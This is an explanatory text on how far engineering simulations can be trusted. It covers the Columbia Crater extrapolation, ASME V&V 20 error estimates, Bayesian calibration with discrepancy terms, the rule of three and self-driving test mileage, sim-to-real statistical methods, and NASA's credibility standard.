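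Oreskes and colleagues quote a real example of the view they criticise, the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition of a validated model as "a good representation of the actual processes occurring in a real system". Matching some water levels can't establish that a model represents those processes well. Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993), in *Ground-water models*, added that the public hears "valid" as "correct", whatever caveats the modellers attach. The US Geological Survey wrote to its own staff about the 1992 paper in *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993), which called it essential to keep a proper perspective on the validity and uncertainty of models.

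Whether a model is right for the right reasons matters only in conditions that nobody has tested. In the earlier example of the car with cancelling errors, the predicted stopping distance was only 0.2 m out at 20 m/s, so the errors made no practical difference. At 10 m/s the program predicts 14.1 m and the car needs 12.6 m. At 30 m/s it predicts 80.1 m but the car needs 83.5 m, which is an error in the dangerous direction.

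The engineers' reply therefore works only if the validation domain, where they have compared the model with measurements, covers the application domain, where they use it. Outside the validation domain they are extrapolating and need some other reason to believe the prediction. This may be unavoidable for nuclear waste, since a model that fits a few decades of data has to predict a site's behaviour over a far longer period. Oreskes and colleagues note that input errors too small to affect the fit can become large over that much time. Engineers who build machines are better placed because they can choose the conditions, repeat a test and sometimes test the finished product. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) are sympathetic to simulation but describe validation as the major bottleneck, though they think engineers can do numerical verification with high confidence.

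### Why coverage gets harder with every condition

Tests that cover each condition separately may not cover the combinations in the application domain. Suppose engineers brake a car at 10 m/s on a dry road and it stops in 11.4 m. At 20 m/s on the dry road it takes 35.5 m, and at 10 m/s on a slippery road it takes 17.7 m. They fit a simple model in which the higher speed adds 24.1 m and the slippery road adds 6.3 m. The model matches all three tests exactly. For 20 m/s on the slippery road, a combination they never tested, it predicts 41.8 m, but the car takes 61 m.

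The untested share grows quickly. Say that engineers test the middle of every range and then push one condition at a time to its highest and lowest values. With two conditions, the outermost test points form a diamond inside a square, and the diamond fills half of it. With three conditions the corresponding shape fills a sixth of the cube. With n conditions it fills

1/(1 × 2 × 3 × … × n)

of the whole, which is under 1% for five conditions and less than one part in three million for ten. Everything else lies in corners where at least two conditions are far from the middle, and a prediction there is an extrapolation even though every number in it is inside its tested range.

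Testing every combination of the highest and lowest values of n conditions would take 2ⁿ tests, or about a thousand for ten conditions. So engineers try to reduce the number of conditions that matter, partly by using physical laws. The Reynolds number, for example, combines density, speed, size and viscosity into a single ratio. Engineers also assume that the response varies smoothly between test points, which is reasonable for a car on a uniform road but not for anything with a threshold, such as a material that is unharmed up to a certain load and then breaks.

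### Crater

About 82 seconds after the Space Shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam came off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Launch film showed the strike but not the damage. Lightweight tiles protected the underside of the wing from heat, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard and brittle composite, protected its front edge.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how Boeing's analysts estimated the size and speed of the foam over the following weekend and put the figures into a formula called Crater. NASA's engineers had devised it in 1966, during the Apollo programme, for impacts by tiny meteoroids, and engineers had adapted it to the Shuttle's tiles between 1979 and 1985. Its usual job was to judge, on launch day, whether ice falling from the tank could do harm. It gives the depth p of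 the hole in a tile:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the component of its velocity perpendicular to the surface, and V* is the minimum speed needed to break the tile's coating. S_T and ρ_T are the tile's compressive strength and density.

Most of the formula is a fit to experiments, and numbers such as 0.0195 and 0.27 have no theoretical basis. Researchers fired or dropped ice and foam onto single tiles, and the largest projectile had a volume of 3 cubic inches (49 cm³). Nobody tested anything bigger because nobody believed bigger debris could hit the Shuttle.

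| Quantity | Range supported by tests | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |
| Volume (cubic inches) | up to 3 | about 1,200 |

The first three values are well inside their ranges. Only the foam's size put it outside the validation domain, by a factor of three in diameter and 400 in volume. At the time, the analysts thought the volume factor was as high as 640.

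Crater's formula gives an answer for debris of any size. Its size term, (L/d)^0.45 × d, is 1.6 for a test block 3 inches long and 1 inch across, and 10.3 for a cylinder 20 inches long and 6 inches across. For the same foam, with the other terms equal, Crater therefore predicts a hole about six times as deep from the cylinder. V* was also unknown for large debris, because the engineers thought that it varied with the debris's volume or mass and had measured it only for small pieces.

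### A record of erring on the safe side

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the Shuttle's aluminium structure to the heat of re-entry. The engineers assessing the strike did not accept the prediction. They regarded Crater as conservative because it had overestimated the depth of holes in tests with small projectiles. It also ignored the dense, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile, and they concluded that the foam would stop there. The board found that they had no theory or experiment to support this conclusion for debris of that size.

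Overprediction in small tests is a validation result, but it establishes the sign of the error only for the conditions tested. Suppose, for illustration, that a formula predicts a depth of 2d while the true depth is d^1.5, where d is the debris size and all measurements are in inches. For debris 0.4 inches across, the formula predicts 0.8 when the true depth is 0.25. At 2 inches, it predicts 4 when the true depth is 2.8. Every test in that range would show the formula to be conservative, but at 6 inches it predicts 12 when the true depth is 14.7. An engineer who plotted the error against size would see the margin shrink from a factor of 3.2 to 1.4 across the tested range, but would miss this trend if the results were reported only as "conservative".

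Using a conservative tool to accept a design requires less evidence than using its conservatism to dismiss a warning. If a tool that exaggerates damage predicts an acceptable hole, the real hole is smaller and therefore also acceptable, however much the tool exaggerates. If it predicts an unacceptable hole, the engineers have to show that the exaggeration is larger than the amount by which the predicted hole exceeds the acceptable size. They had no figure for the exaggeration for foam of this size.

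The managers did not get a clear account of the uncertainty. One slide had a title about test data indicating "conservatism", and only its last lines gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches and that of the test pieces as 3. Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting data who analysed the slide for the board, suggested that the title should have stated that the models were irrelevant. At the managers' meeting on 24 January, a spoken summary mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but reported no threat to flight safety.

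The engineers had told the managers' technical staff that Crater was being used far outside its database, and they had asked for better evidence. The board counted three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, which military equipment might have taken. A picture could have let the engineers observe the wing instead of extrapolating. Managers did not pursue the requests, partly because they already believed that foam could not seriously harm the Shuttle. On 1 February, hot gas entered the left wing during re-entry, Columbia broke up and its seven astronauts died.

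### The leading edge

The foam had struck one of the carbon-carbon panels, not the tiles. The engineers had a different formula for these panels, similar to Crater. This formula was meant to help designers choose a panel's thickness, and it was based on 1984 tests with ice cylinders 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long. According to the formula, debris would go through a panel at impact angles above 15 degrees. Another team had calculated 15 possible strikes, and the only one on the leading edge had an angle of 21 degrees.

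The engineers set aside this second warning too. Foam is much less dense than ice, so they judged that it would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. They made no calculation to support the new limit, and some of them were uncomfortable with it. Mass also mattered, and a foam block of 1,200 cubic inches weighs 1.67 pounds, more than 20 times as much as an ice cylinder of the size used in 1984, which weighs about 0.07 pounds.

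After the accident, the board had foam blocks of that weight fired from a gas gun at wing panels taken from other Shuttles. The first panel cracked, though probably not badly enough to let in a dangerous amount of hot gas. The second was panel 8, the position where other evidence placed the strike. A block hit it at 777 feet per second (237 m/s) and left a hole about 16 by 17 inches.

The test refuted the belief that foam was no danger to the panels, which had made the 21-degree limit seem plausible. The board needed the test for that reason, since some people at NASA still doubted the analysis that pointed to the foam. The test does not strictly refute the limit itself, because the angle was 25.1 degrees, including 3 degrees to account for the foam's spin, and the investigators aimed where they expected the highest loads.

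### Why the same stretch worked for the tiles

The engineers' conclusion that the foam strike would not lead to burn-through at the tiles, which the board criticised most sharply, was probably correct for a strike at a shallow angle. Investigators also fired foam at tiles on a landing gear door and saw only insignificant damage at angles below 20 degrees. The speed and angle at which damage began were consistent with 1999 tests using much smaller pieces of foam.

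The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003), a study by the Southwest Research Institute, describes a model of foam striking tile, built from crush tests on samples of both materials. The study compares the model with 1999 tests in which 1-inch foam cubes hit tiles. In one of these, the real crater was 0.25 inches deep and the computed one about 0.3 inches. In the model, a tile starts to crush when the pressure on it exceeds about 50 pounds per square inch, and whether this happens depends mainly on the foam's speed at right angles to the tile. Foam travelling at 700 feet per second does no damage when it arrives at 15 degrees, where its right-angle speed is 181 feet per second, but leaves a crater at 23 degrees, where that speed is 274 feet per second.

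A larger foam block at the same speed and angle presses on a larger area, but the pressure at each point is about the same, so the block's size has little effect on whether a tile begins to crush. A wing panel, however, bends and breaks under the total load, which is the pressure multiplied by the area. At 50 pounds per square inch, a 1-inch cube pushes with a force of 50 pounds, while a block face of 11.5 by 5.5 inches pushes with about 3,200. Extrapolating from small debris to large was fairly harmless for the tiles but disastrous for the panels, and engineers could not have learned this from the small tests alone.

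Physical understanding of this kind can justify a prediction outside the validation domain, because it explains why the untested condition should not matter. That understanding also needs checking, and the landing gear door tests provided a check for the tile model. The panel model was less accurate at first, and a rib in the first panel failed at a lower stress than predicted. The board recommended that NASA replace Crater with validated models based on physics, and the agency later wrote a general standard for judging simulations. Better programs existed before the flight, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them for this use because of the time needed to check them against tests.

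The board found another extrapolation, unrelated to foam, in the Shuttle's bolt catchers. When the Shuttle dropped its solid rocket boosters, explosive charges broke the large bolts holding them, and the catchers trapped the upper halves to keep them from hitting the spacecraft. NASA had tested a bolt catcher 24 years earlier, but with different fastenings, a different energy-absorbing core and no heat-resistant coating. It accepted the later design based on analysis and its similarity to the tested one, without testing it. When the board ordered tests, every catcher failed well below the expected 68,000 pounds. One failed at 44,000 pounds, less than the roughly 46,000 a breaking bolt delivers. Its safety factor was 0.96, and the requirement was 1.4.

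## Measuring the difference between simulation and reality

Columbia's analysts believed that Crater exaggerated damage, but they had no estimate of its error to compare with the size of the hole it predicted. Engineers can estimate a simulator's error by comparing its output with measurements, as long as they also work out how far to trust the comparison. The simplest case compares one prediction with one measurement. Failure rates are harder to compare because the failure that matters may never happen in the tests.

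### One prediction and one measurement

Let S be the simulated value of a quantity of interest and D the measured value. ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009) starts from the comparison error,

E = S − D

This is not yet the error of the model, because the measurement is slightly wrong too, and so are the inputs and the arithmetic. Freitas (2010), in *Effective Use of V&V20 Solution Verification Methodology*, who was vice-chairman of the committee behind the standard, breaks it down as

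E = δ_model + δ_input + δ_num − δ_D

Here δ_model is the model-form error, δ_input comes from wrong input values, δ_num is the numerical error and δ_D is the error in the measurement. Nobody knows the last three exactly, or engineers would simply correct for them. But engineers can estimate how large each is likely to be, and they express this as a standard uncertainty u, an estimate of the standard deviation of the error. Independent errors partly cancel, so the uncertainties combine as a root sum of squares, which the standard calls the validation uncertainty:

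u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

Numerical uncertainty is estimated from a mesh refinement study, and experimental uncertainty from the accuracy of the instruments. To estimate the input uncertainty, u_input, engineers can change each input slightly and see how much the result changes. For a car braking from 20 m/s on a dry road, raising the friction coefficient by 0.01 shortens the stopping distance by 0.32 m, and adding 0.01 s of delay lengthens it by 0.2 m. If the friction coefficient is uncertain by 0.05 and the delay by 0.06 s, they contribute 1.6 m and 1.2 m, and the root sum of squares gives a u_input of 2.0 m.

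Suppose a simulation predicts 105 and the experiment gives 100, with a numerical uncertainty of 1, an input uncertainty of 2 and a measurement uncertainty of 2. The difference E is 5 and the combined uncertainty u_val is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the estimated model error is 5 ± 3. To give a range with 95% confidence, engineers have to assume a distribution for the errors. If the errors are normally distributed, the range is roughly 5 ± 2u_val, or −1 to 11, so the model could be exactly right or as much as 11 too high.

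*An Overview of ASME V&V 20* (Coleman, 2008) gives two rules of thumb for estimating model error that don't assume a shape for the error distribution. They compare E, the simulated value minus the measured value, with u_val, the standard uncertainty in E due to numerical error, simulation inputs and measurement. When the magnitude of E is much larger than u_val, the model error is probably about E. When it is no larger than u_val, the model error is probably no bigger than the other errors combined, and the experiment can't be used to separate them.

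Using the second rule as a pass mark, so that a model counts as validated whenever E is smaller than u_val, would reward bad experiments. If the measurement uncertainty in the example were 10 instead of 2, u_val would be 10.2 and the error of 5 would pass easily. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, stress that the procedure estimates a model's accuracy and is not a pass/fail exercise. If a design can tolerate an error of 12, the experiment with an uncertainty of 2 supports the model because its 95% interval ends at 11, but the one with an uncertainty of 10 doesn't because its interval extends to about 25.

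The method grew out of a US Navy research programme in the late 1990s to find out whether warship designers could rely on programs that simulate the flow around a hull. Researchers compared two such programs with model tests in three towing tanks. The standard's worked example is a heat exchanger made of a tube with fins. It compares a model with measurements, then adds the thermal resistance at the joint between fin and tube to the model and repeats the comparison. Used this way, the interval helps engineers find physics missing from a model.

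The root sum of squares is valid only if the errors are independent. If the same thermometer provides temperatures for both the simulation and the calculation of the measured heat flow, its error affects both S and D, and the standard uses a longer formula. Some analysts also leave out u_input. Freitas accepts this, but the estimated model error then includes the input errors and applies only to the model with those inputs. Changing the inputs creates a new model that needs its own comparison.

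An error estimate of 5 ± 3 describes the model only at the conditions of the experiment. To correct a simulator at other conditions, engineers need to know how its error varies with those conditions.

### Errors that hide inside parameters

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed the description that most later work builds on. For a measurement D taken at conditions x, it is

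D(x) = c·S(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

S(x, θ) is the simulator's output with parameters θ, and c is a scale factor. The discrepancy δ(x) is the systematic difference that remains even with the best parameter values, and ε is random measurement noise. Engineers estimate all of these together from the data. Kennedy and O'Hagan illustrated the method with measurements from a radiation release at Tomsk, Russia.

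Engineers can model the discrepancy between simulation and reality, δ(x), as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. Before seeing any data, they state roughly how large the discrepancy might be and how smoothly it varies. If braking tests then show that the simulator underestimates stopping distance by 2 m at 20 m/s, they can infer an error of nearly 2 m at 21 m/s but very little about the error at 40 m/s.

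Most calibration leaves δ(x) out. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, examined what goes wrong, using an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. The simulator assumes that work is β times effort, and the true efficiency β is 0.65. The real machine also loses some work to friction, and loses a larger share at higher effort. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the estimates of β from measurements at efforts between 2 and 6:

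| Measurements | Estimated β | Stated standard deviation | Distance from 0.65, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.533 | 0.023 | 5 |
| 31 | 0.529 | 0.011 | 11 |
| 91 | 0.528 | 0.007 | 17 |

The calibration could adjust only the efficiency, so it lowered that value to make up for the friction. More data reduced the uncertainty around the wrong value. The engineers who lowered the car's friction coefficient to compensate for a wrong brake delay made the same kind of error.

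The false efficiency value gives useful predictions within the range of the data. At an effort of 4, the machine does 2.17 units of work. The calibrated simulator predicts 2.11, while the true efficiency of 0.65 would give 2.6. Outside that range, at an effort of 20, the machine does 6.5 units but the calibrated simulator predicts 10.6.

O'Hagan's second example is closer to a safety calculation. An object heats up in a hot medium, then cools as the medium cools. Its real peak temperature is 12.17. After calibration on 91 measurements that span the peak, the simulator predicts a peak of 11.85 with a standard deviation of 0.08. A designer who added a margin of three standard deviations would plan for 12.09, which the object would exceed.

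Adding the discrepancy term helps only partly. In the machine example, the range for β becomes much wider and no longer closes in on the wrong value, but it still misses 0.65. Predictions become accurate within the range of the data and improve there with more data, but not beyond it, where the data give no information about the discrepancy. Far from the data, the correction fades to zero and leaves only the calibrated simulator. Such a term fitted to Crater's small test projectiles would have given no correction for a block of foam 400 times as large.

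The data determine only the sum of the simulator and the discrepancy. For any value of β, some curve δ(x) makes up the difference exactly, so statisticians call the model unidentifiable. Unlimited measurements would reveal the machine's true behaviour within the tested range, but not β. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true value of β only when they added realistic knowledge about the discrepancy, in this case that friction losses are zero at zero effort and grow with effort.

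*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) proposes a model of the discrepancy between simulation and reality that makes the physical parameters identifiable under mild conditions. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) pools information from several individuals, using simulated data and a deliberately simplified model of blood flow. In its tests, calibration without a discrepancy term underestimated both physical parameters. With the term, the estimates covered the true values for every individual, though some were very uncertain. Assuming that all individuals shared the same discrepancy reduced that uncertainty by 34% for one parameter and 47% for the other. This worked because their discrepancies were similar.

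*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the errors left after calibration form a smooth pattern, for example when the simulator is too high at low speeds and too low at high speeds. This is sensible, but not seeing a pattern is weak evidence that there is no discrepancy. O'Hagan points out that even with the simple machine, it takes a lot of data to see that the real curve bends.

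### The rule of three

Many safety requirements limit how often something may fail. For these, the simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between the real and the simulated probability of failure:

g = p_real − p_sim

Suppose that engineers brake a car 300 times, on roads chosen at random from those it will meet, and it always stops in time. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of n stops in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

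(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 300 stops without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the car fails in no more than about 1% of stops. If the failure rate were higher, 300 straight successes would happen less than one time in twenty.

A simulator could easily run a million stops. If none fails, the same rule limits the simulated failure rate to three in a million. For the real car, this gives

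p_real = p_sim + g ≤ 0.000003 + g

If nobody knows how large g might be, the million simulated runs can't lower the limit below the 1% set by the 300 real stops. In the earlier example, where engineers assumed too narrow a range of friction, no simulated stop failed, but more than a quarter of real stops would have. Ten real stops would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

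A limit on g makes the simulation valuable. If other evidence showed that the real failure rate exceeded the simulated one by at most 0.1 percentage points, the million clean runs would limit the real rate to about 0.1%, a tenth of the limit from the 300 stops alone.

That other evidence has to come from tests of components, from physical understanding, as with foam hitting the Shuttle's tiles, or from measurements that record more than whether the car passed. Counting passes and failures in the same 300 stops isn't enough. If the engineers simulated each stop and the simulator agreed with the car every time, the rule of three would still allow the two to disagree in up to 1% of cases, so the engineers could claim no more than the 300 stops had already shown.

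Measuring stopping distance gives more information than recording a pass or fail, because stops in 35 m and 39.9 m both pass a 40 m limit but with very different margins. If 300 test stops average 35.5 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, the limit is 4.5 standard deviations above the average, and the chance of exceeding it under a normal distribution is about three in a million. That estimate assumes the distribution holds well beyond the distances seen in testing. If one road in a thousand has a patch of ice on which the car can't stop in time, the failure rate is about 300 times higher than calculated, and there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 stops was on such a road.

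### Billions of miles

In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, calculates that developers would have to drive a self-driving fleet 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no more deadly than human drivers. That distance is 3 divided by the human death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

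That is the easiest version of the problem, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock's other questions allow for some deaths, and the distances become much longer:

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, given no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
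| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A safer car is harder to assess because it produces fewer failures to count. A smaller improvement also takes more driving to demonstrate. For a fleet only 5% safer than human drivers, the required distance rises from 11 billion miles to 215 billion. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years, which was nearly enough to draw some conclusions about crashes but far from enough to draw any about deaths.

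*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This hardly affects the figures above, because the 275 million miles come from the exact formula for a run without failures, and the 8.8 billion correspond to 96 expected deaths, enough for a bell curve to work well. The bigger weakness, which Kalra and Paddock raise themselves, is that they treated the human death rate as a fixed, known number. It had fallen from 1.73 in 1994, so a fleet that took decades to demonstrate its safety would be compared with an outdated benchmark.

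*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report on autonomous vehicles, concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety." It listed simulation among the methods that could supplement driving, but warned that uncertainty would remain even with those methods. A billion simulated miles cost little, but like a million simulated stops, they cannot show how safe a vehicle is on real roads unless there is a known limit on the gap between simulation and reality.

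### Pairing real trials with simulated ones

Engineers can still use a simulator with an unknown error to learn more from each real test. They run some real tests and simulate the same cases, then simulate many more cases without running real tests of them.

Suppose 100 real stops on randomly chosen roads have an average stopping distance of 36.0 m. The simulator gives an average of 35.0 m for the same 100 roads and 35.6 m for 10,000 roads chosen in the same way. It underestimates stopping distance by 1 m on the test roads, but the difference between its two averages indicates that stops on those roads were 0.6 m shorter than usual. Adding 0.6 m to the real average gives a better estimate of the average over all such roads, 36.6 m. The simulator's constant error doesn't affect the 0.6 m correction because it cancels when one simulated average is subtracted from the other.

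The gain depends on the correlation r, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely real and simulated results rise and fall together from case to case. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a paper mainly from the chip maker Nvidia, call the simulated results control variates and scale the correction by a factor chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. With n paired trials and k extra simulations, the variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

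(1 − r²·k/(k + n))

times what it would be with the real trials alone. As k grows, this factor approaches 1 − r². For a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.19. A large simulated sample can therefore cut the variance by up to 81%, as if the engineers had run about five times as many real trials. For a correlation of 0.5, the most they can gain is 25%, however many simulations they run.

Luo and colleagues tested combining real and simulated data on recorded drives, which a simulator reconstructed from the car's sensor logs. They estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle across 138 drives through intersections. The real and simulated distances had a correlation above 0.9, and 781 extra simulations cut the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Reaching the same precision with real data alone would have taken 807 drives. On curved roads, with 75 paired drives, the reduction was 69.5%.

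The same method barely helped with a four-legged robot. The researchers compared how accurately the robot followed speed commands in 200 real trials and in simulation. The correlation was only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. They then trained a small model on some of the paired trials to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to about 0.6 but used up trials, so the variance fell by only about 6%, equivalent to adding about 13 real trials.

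Luo and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their method. It requires real and simulated cases drawn at random from the conditions the machine will meet, but companies tend to collect the interesting and dangerous ones. It also estimates an average, and a vehicle whose distance to the nearest car averages 10 m can still collide occasionally.

### Statistical guarantees and what they assume

The variance formula describes typical precision, but a safety case often needs an interval that contains the true value with a stated probability, even after only a few dozen trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method for calculating such an interval. SureSim uses paired trials to correct the bias of a large set of simulations. Its interval is valid for any number of trials, as long as the cases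 are random draws from the same population and the scores lie within known limits.

The test used a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items and put them down. Its controllers had learned from human demonstrations. Each attempt was scored from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success).

| Controller and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
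| Trained on one object, five positions | 0.72 | over 25% |
| Trained on seven objects, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| The same controller, without the hardest position | −0.05 | none |

In the first case, 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90% interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.160, a modest gain. At a correlation of 0.72, Luo and colleagues' formula would cut the variance by nearly half. Part of the difference arises because SureSim's guarantee holds after only 60 trials, which requires a wider interval. SureSim also gives the simulated scores full weight instead of scaling them to suit the correlation.

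In the last two rows of the table, the robot, controller and simulator are the same, but removing one starting position eliminated the correlation. The simulator could distinguish a hard position from an easy one, but it couldn't predict which objects the robot would drop in the easy positions. So engineers can't assume that a correlation measured on one set of cases will hold for another, even with the same simulator.

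Extra simulations also stopped helping after a point. In one check, Badithela and colleagues ran up to 50,000, but SureSim's interval had stopped shrinking by about 5,000. Beyond that, its width depended on how much the real and simulated scores differed in the 60 pairs. The interval should stop shrinking, because extra simulations add no data about real robots. When the researchers used a second simulator in place of reality, so that they knew the right answer, intervals based on control variates and an estimated variance became less reliable as they added simulations.

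The experiment did not quite meet its assumption that the 120 real objects and the extra simulated ones came from one population. No large collection of objects with matching 3D models existed, so the researchers took the extra objects from a public library and removed those unlike the real set.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) contrasts methods of this kind, which estimate the correction from paired trials, with methods that assume a limit on the gap in advance and so need no paired trials. If simulation shows a failure rate of at most 2% and engineers assume that the gap is at most 3 percentage points, they can certify a rate of at most 5%. But if the gap is 8 points, the certificate is false, and nothing in the simulations reveals it. To bound performance from both sides, engineers need a correct limit on the gap in each direction. A more cautious limit is safer,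 but each point added to it loosens the certified bound by a point.

Other researchers try to bound the gap at every condition. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, a paper from March 2026, does this with samples and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the gap can change from one condition to the next. For example, if the gap in stopping distance is 0.2 m at 20 m/s and can't change by more than 0.1 m for each 1 m/s change in speed, it is at most 0.7 m anywhere between 15 and 25 m/s. The bound holds over the whole range with a stated probability. It fails if the system has a threshold that the constant doesn't allow for, such as the speed at which a tyre starts to float on water. The paper's samples also come from a detailed simulator, so its guarantee covers the difference between a simpler mathematical model and that simulator, but not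 the difference between the simulator and a physical machine.

A third approach, conformal prediction, uses past errors to set a likely upper limit on the next one. Suppose engineers have 99 paired runs and rank the simulator's errors from smallest to largest. A new error is equally likely to fall in any position among them, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th. The method doesn't assume a particular distribution of errors, but the runs have to be exchangeable, meaning that the new case comes from the same mix as the old ones.

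*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, cautions that the guarantee generally applies to all cases taken together, not to each scenario separately. If 90% of drives are on dry roads and 10% are on icy ones, the limit could hold for 99% of the dry drives but only 59% of the icy ones and still hold for 95% overall.

### Why rare failures remain out of reach

All of these methods estimate the gap from real trials, so they provide little information about failures that don't occur in those trials. If the car passes all 300 stops, every real result is the same and has no correlation with anything. A method that estimates the variance from the data would put both the variance and the failure rate at exactly zero, with no uncertainty. A method with a proper guarantee avoids this mistake but can do little better than the rule of three. Conformal prediction has the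 same limitation, because even the largest of 99 errors covers the next case with a probability of only 99%. A bound that covers all but one case in a million would need nearly a million pairs.

In Kalra and Paddock's easiest case, a fleet of a hundred cars must drive 275 million miles. Under the optimistic assumption that a simulator could replace four out of five of those miles, the fleet would still need two and a half years to drive the remaining 55 million. A reduction that large would require a correlation of about 0.9 between simulated and real deaths, which nobody could measure without a large number of real deaths.

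Engineers can simulate rare conditions such as icy roads far more often than they occur, then give those runs less weight in the results. This technique, called importance sampling, gives a precise simulated failure rate from fewer runs. It does not change the gap between simulation and reality, which may well be larger on ice, where friction is harder to model.

Engineers can also choose real trials selectively instead of at random. Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating them where the simulator and reality differ most. The average would then need reweighting, because the sample would no longer represent ordinary use. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* lists the choice of trials as an open problem. It proposes comparing targeted with random selection under a fixed budget, using a separate set of physical tests to judge which reduced the uncertainty more.

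## Grading how far a simulation can be trusted

Measuring the gap between simulation and reality requires real trials, and managers often have to decide before anyone has run enough of them. In January 2003, NASA's managers had only a prediction for Columbia from the Crater formula, which was based on much smaller impacts, and a few words about uncertainty. NASA later set up a scheme for grading the evidence behind a simulation and reporting the grades to decision-makers.

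### Why NASA wrote a standard

A year after the accident, a NASA team reviewed which of the accident board's findings applied to the whole agency. It called for a standard for developing, documenting and operating models and simulations. According to *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Babula, Bertch and colleagues, none of the team's objectives mentioned a scale for credibility, the degree to which evidence justifies relying on a model's result for a particular decision. Christopher Scolese, then NASA's chief engineer, added the scale in 2006 because he wanted a standard way to assess any simulation behind a decision that affects human safety or mission success. NASA issued the first full version of the standard in July 2008 and the current one, NASA-STD-7009B, in March 2024.

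NASA also had a reason for the standard beyond Columbia. The standard's handbook (NASA, 2026) explains that makers of commercial aircraft can reduce their risk with many hours of flight testing, while NASA often builds a single vehicle and flies it once. In slides about the standard (NASA, 2010), the chief engineer describes a growing reliance on simulation where "end-to-end or even major element tests are difficult at best".

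The standard binds a project only when an official directive cites it, though NASA strongly recommends it for critical decisions.

### How much depends on the answer

A project first rates the criticality of each simulation, which combines the harm a wrong decision could do with the simulation's influence on that decision. Harm to people ranges from negligible, through first aid and minor or severe injury, to permanent disability or death. Influence is "controlling" if the simulation is the only information available, and "negligible" if engineers have ample tests of the real system in its real environment.

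| Influence of the simulation | Negligible harm | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | green | yellow | red | red | red |
| Significant | green | yellow | yellow | red | red |
| Moderate | green | yellow | yellow | yellow | red |
| Minor | green | green | green | yellow | yellow |
| Negligible | green | green | green | green | yellow |

In a red box, the project should follow the whole standard. In a yellow box, its managers and NASA's technical authority decide together, and in a green box there is no pressing need to follow it. Crater's prediction for Columbia would have fallen in a red box, because the possible harm was catastrophic and the only other information came from tests with tiny projectiles.

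### The factors and their levels

NASA splits the grading into two assessments. One covers how engineers built the model and is done by the time they release it. The other covers a particular use of the model. Together they have eleven factors, each graded from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. Review and management count twice, once in each assessment.

| Factor | What earns level 1 | What earns level 4 |
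|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree (data used to build the model) | some data traceable to informal documents | all data traceable to the real system and accurate enough |
| Verification | informal checks | reliable checks of the whole model, with all errors within limits |
| Validation | a sound concept on paper | agreement with the real system in service |
| Use assessment | a first use, or one very unlike earlier uses | a use inside the validation domain and nearly identical to earlier ones |
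| Input pedigree (data fed into this run) | some data traceable to informal documents | all data traceable to the real system and accurate enough |
| Uncertainty | a list of sources, described in words | statistical analysis of every output |
| Robustness (which inputs change the result) | a guess from similar problems | known effects for most inputs and many combinations |
| Technical review (two factors) | informal review by colleagues | independent reviewers who reproduce the findings |
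| Process management (two factors) | informally documented roles and procedures | measurements and user feedback that improve the process |

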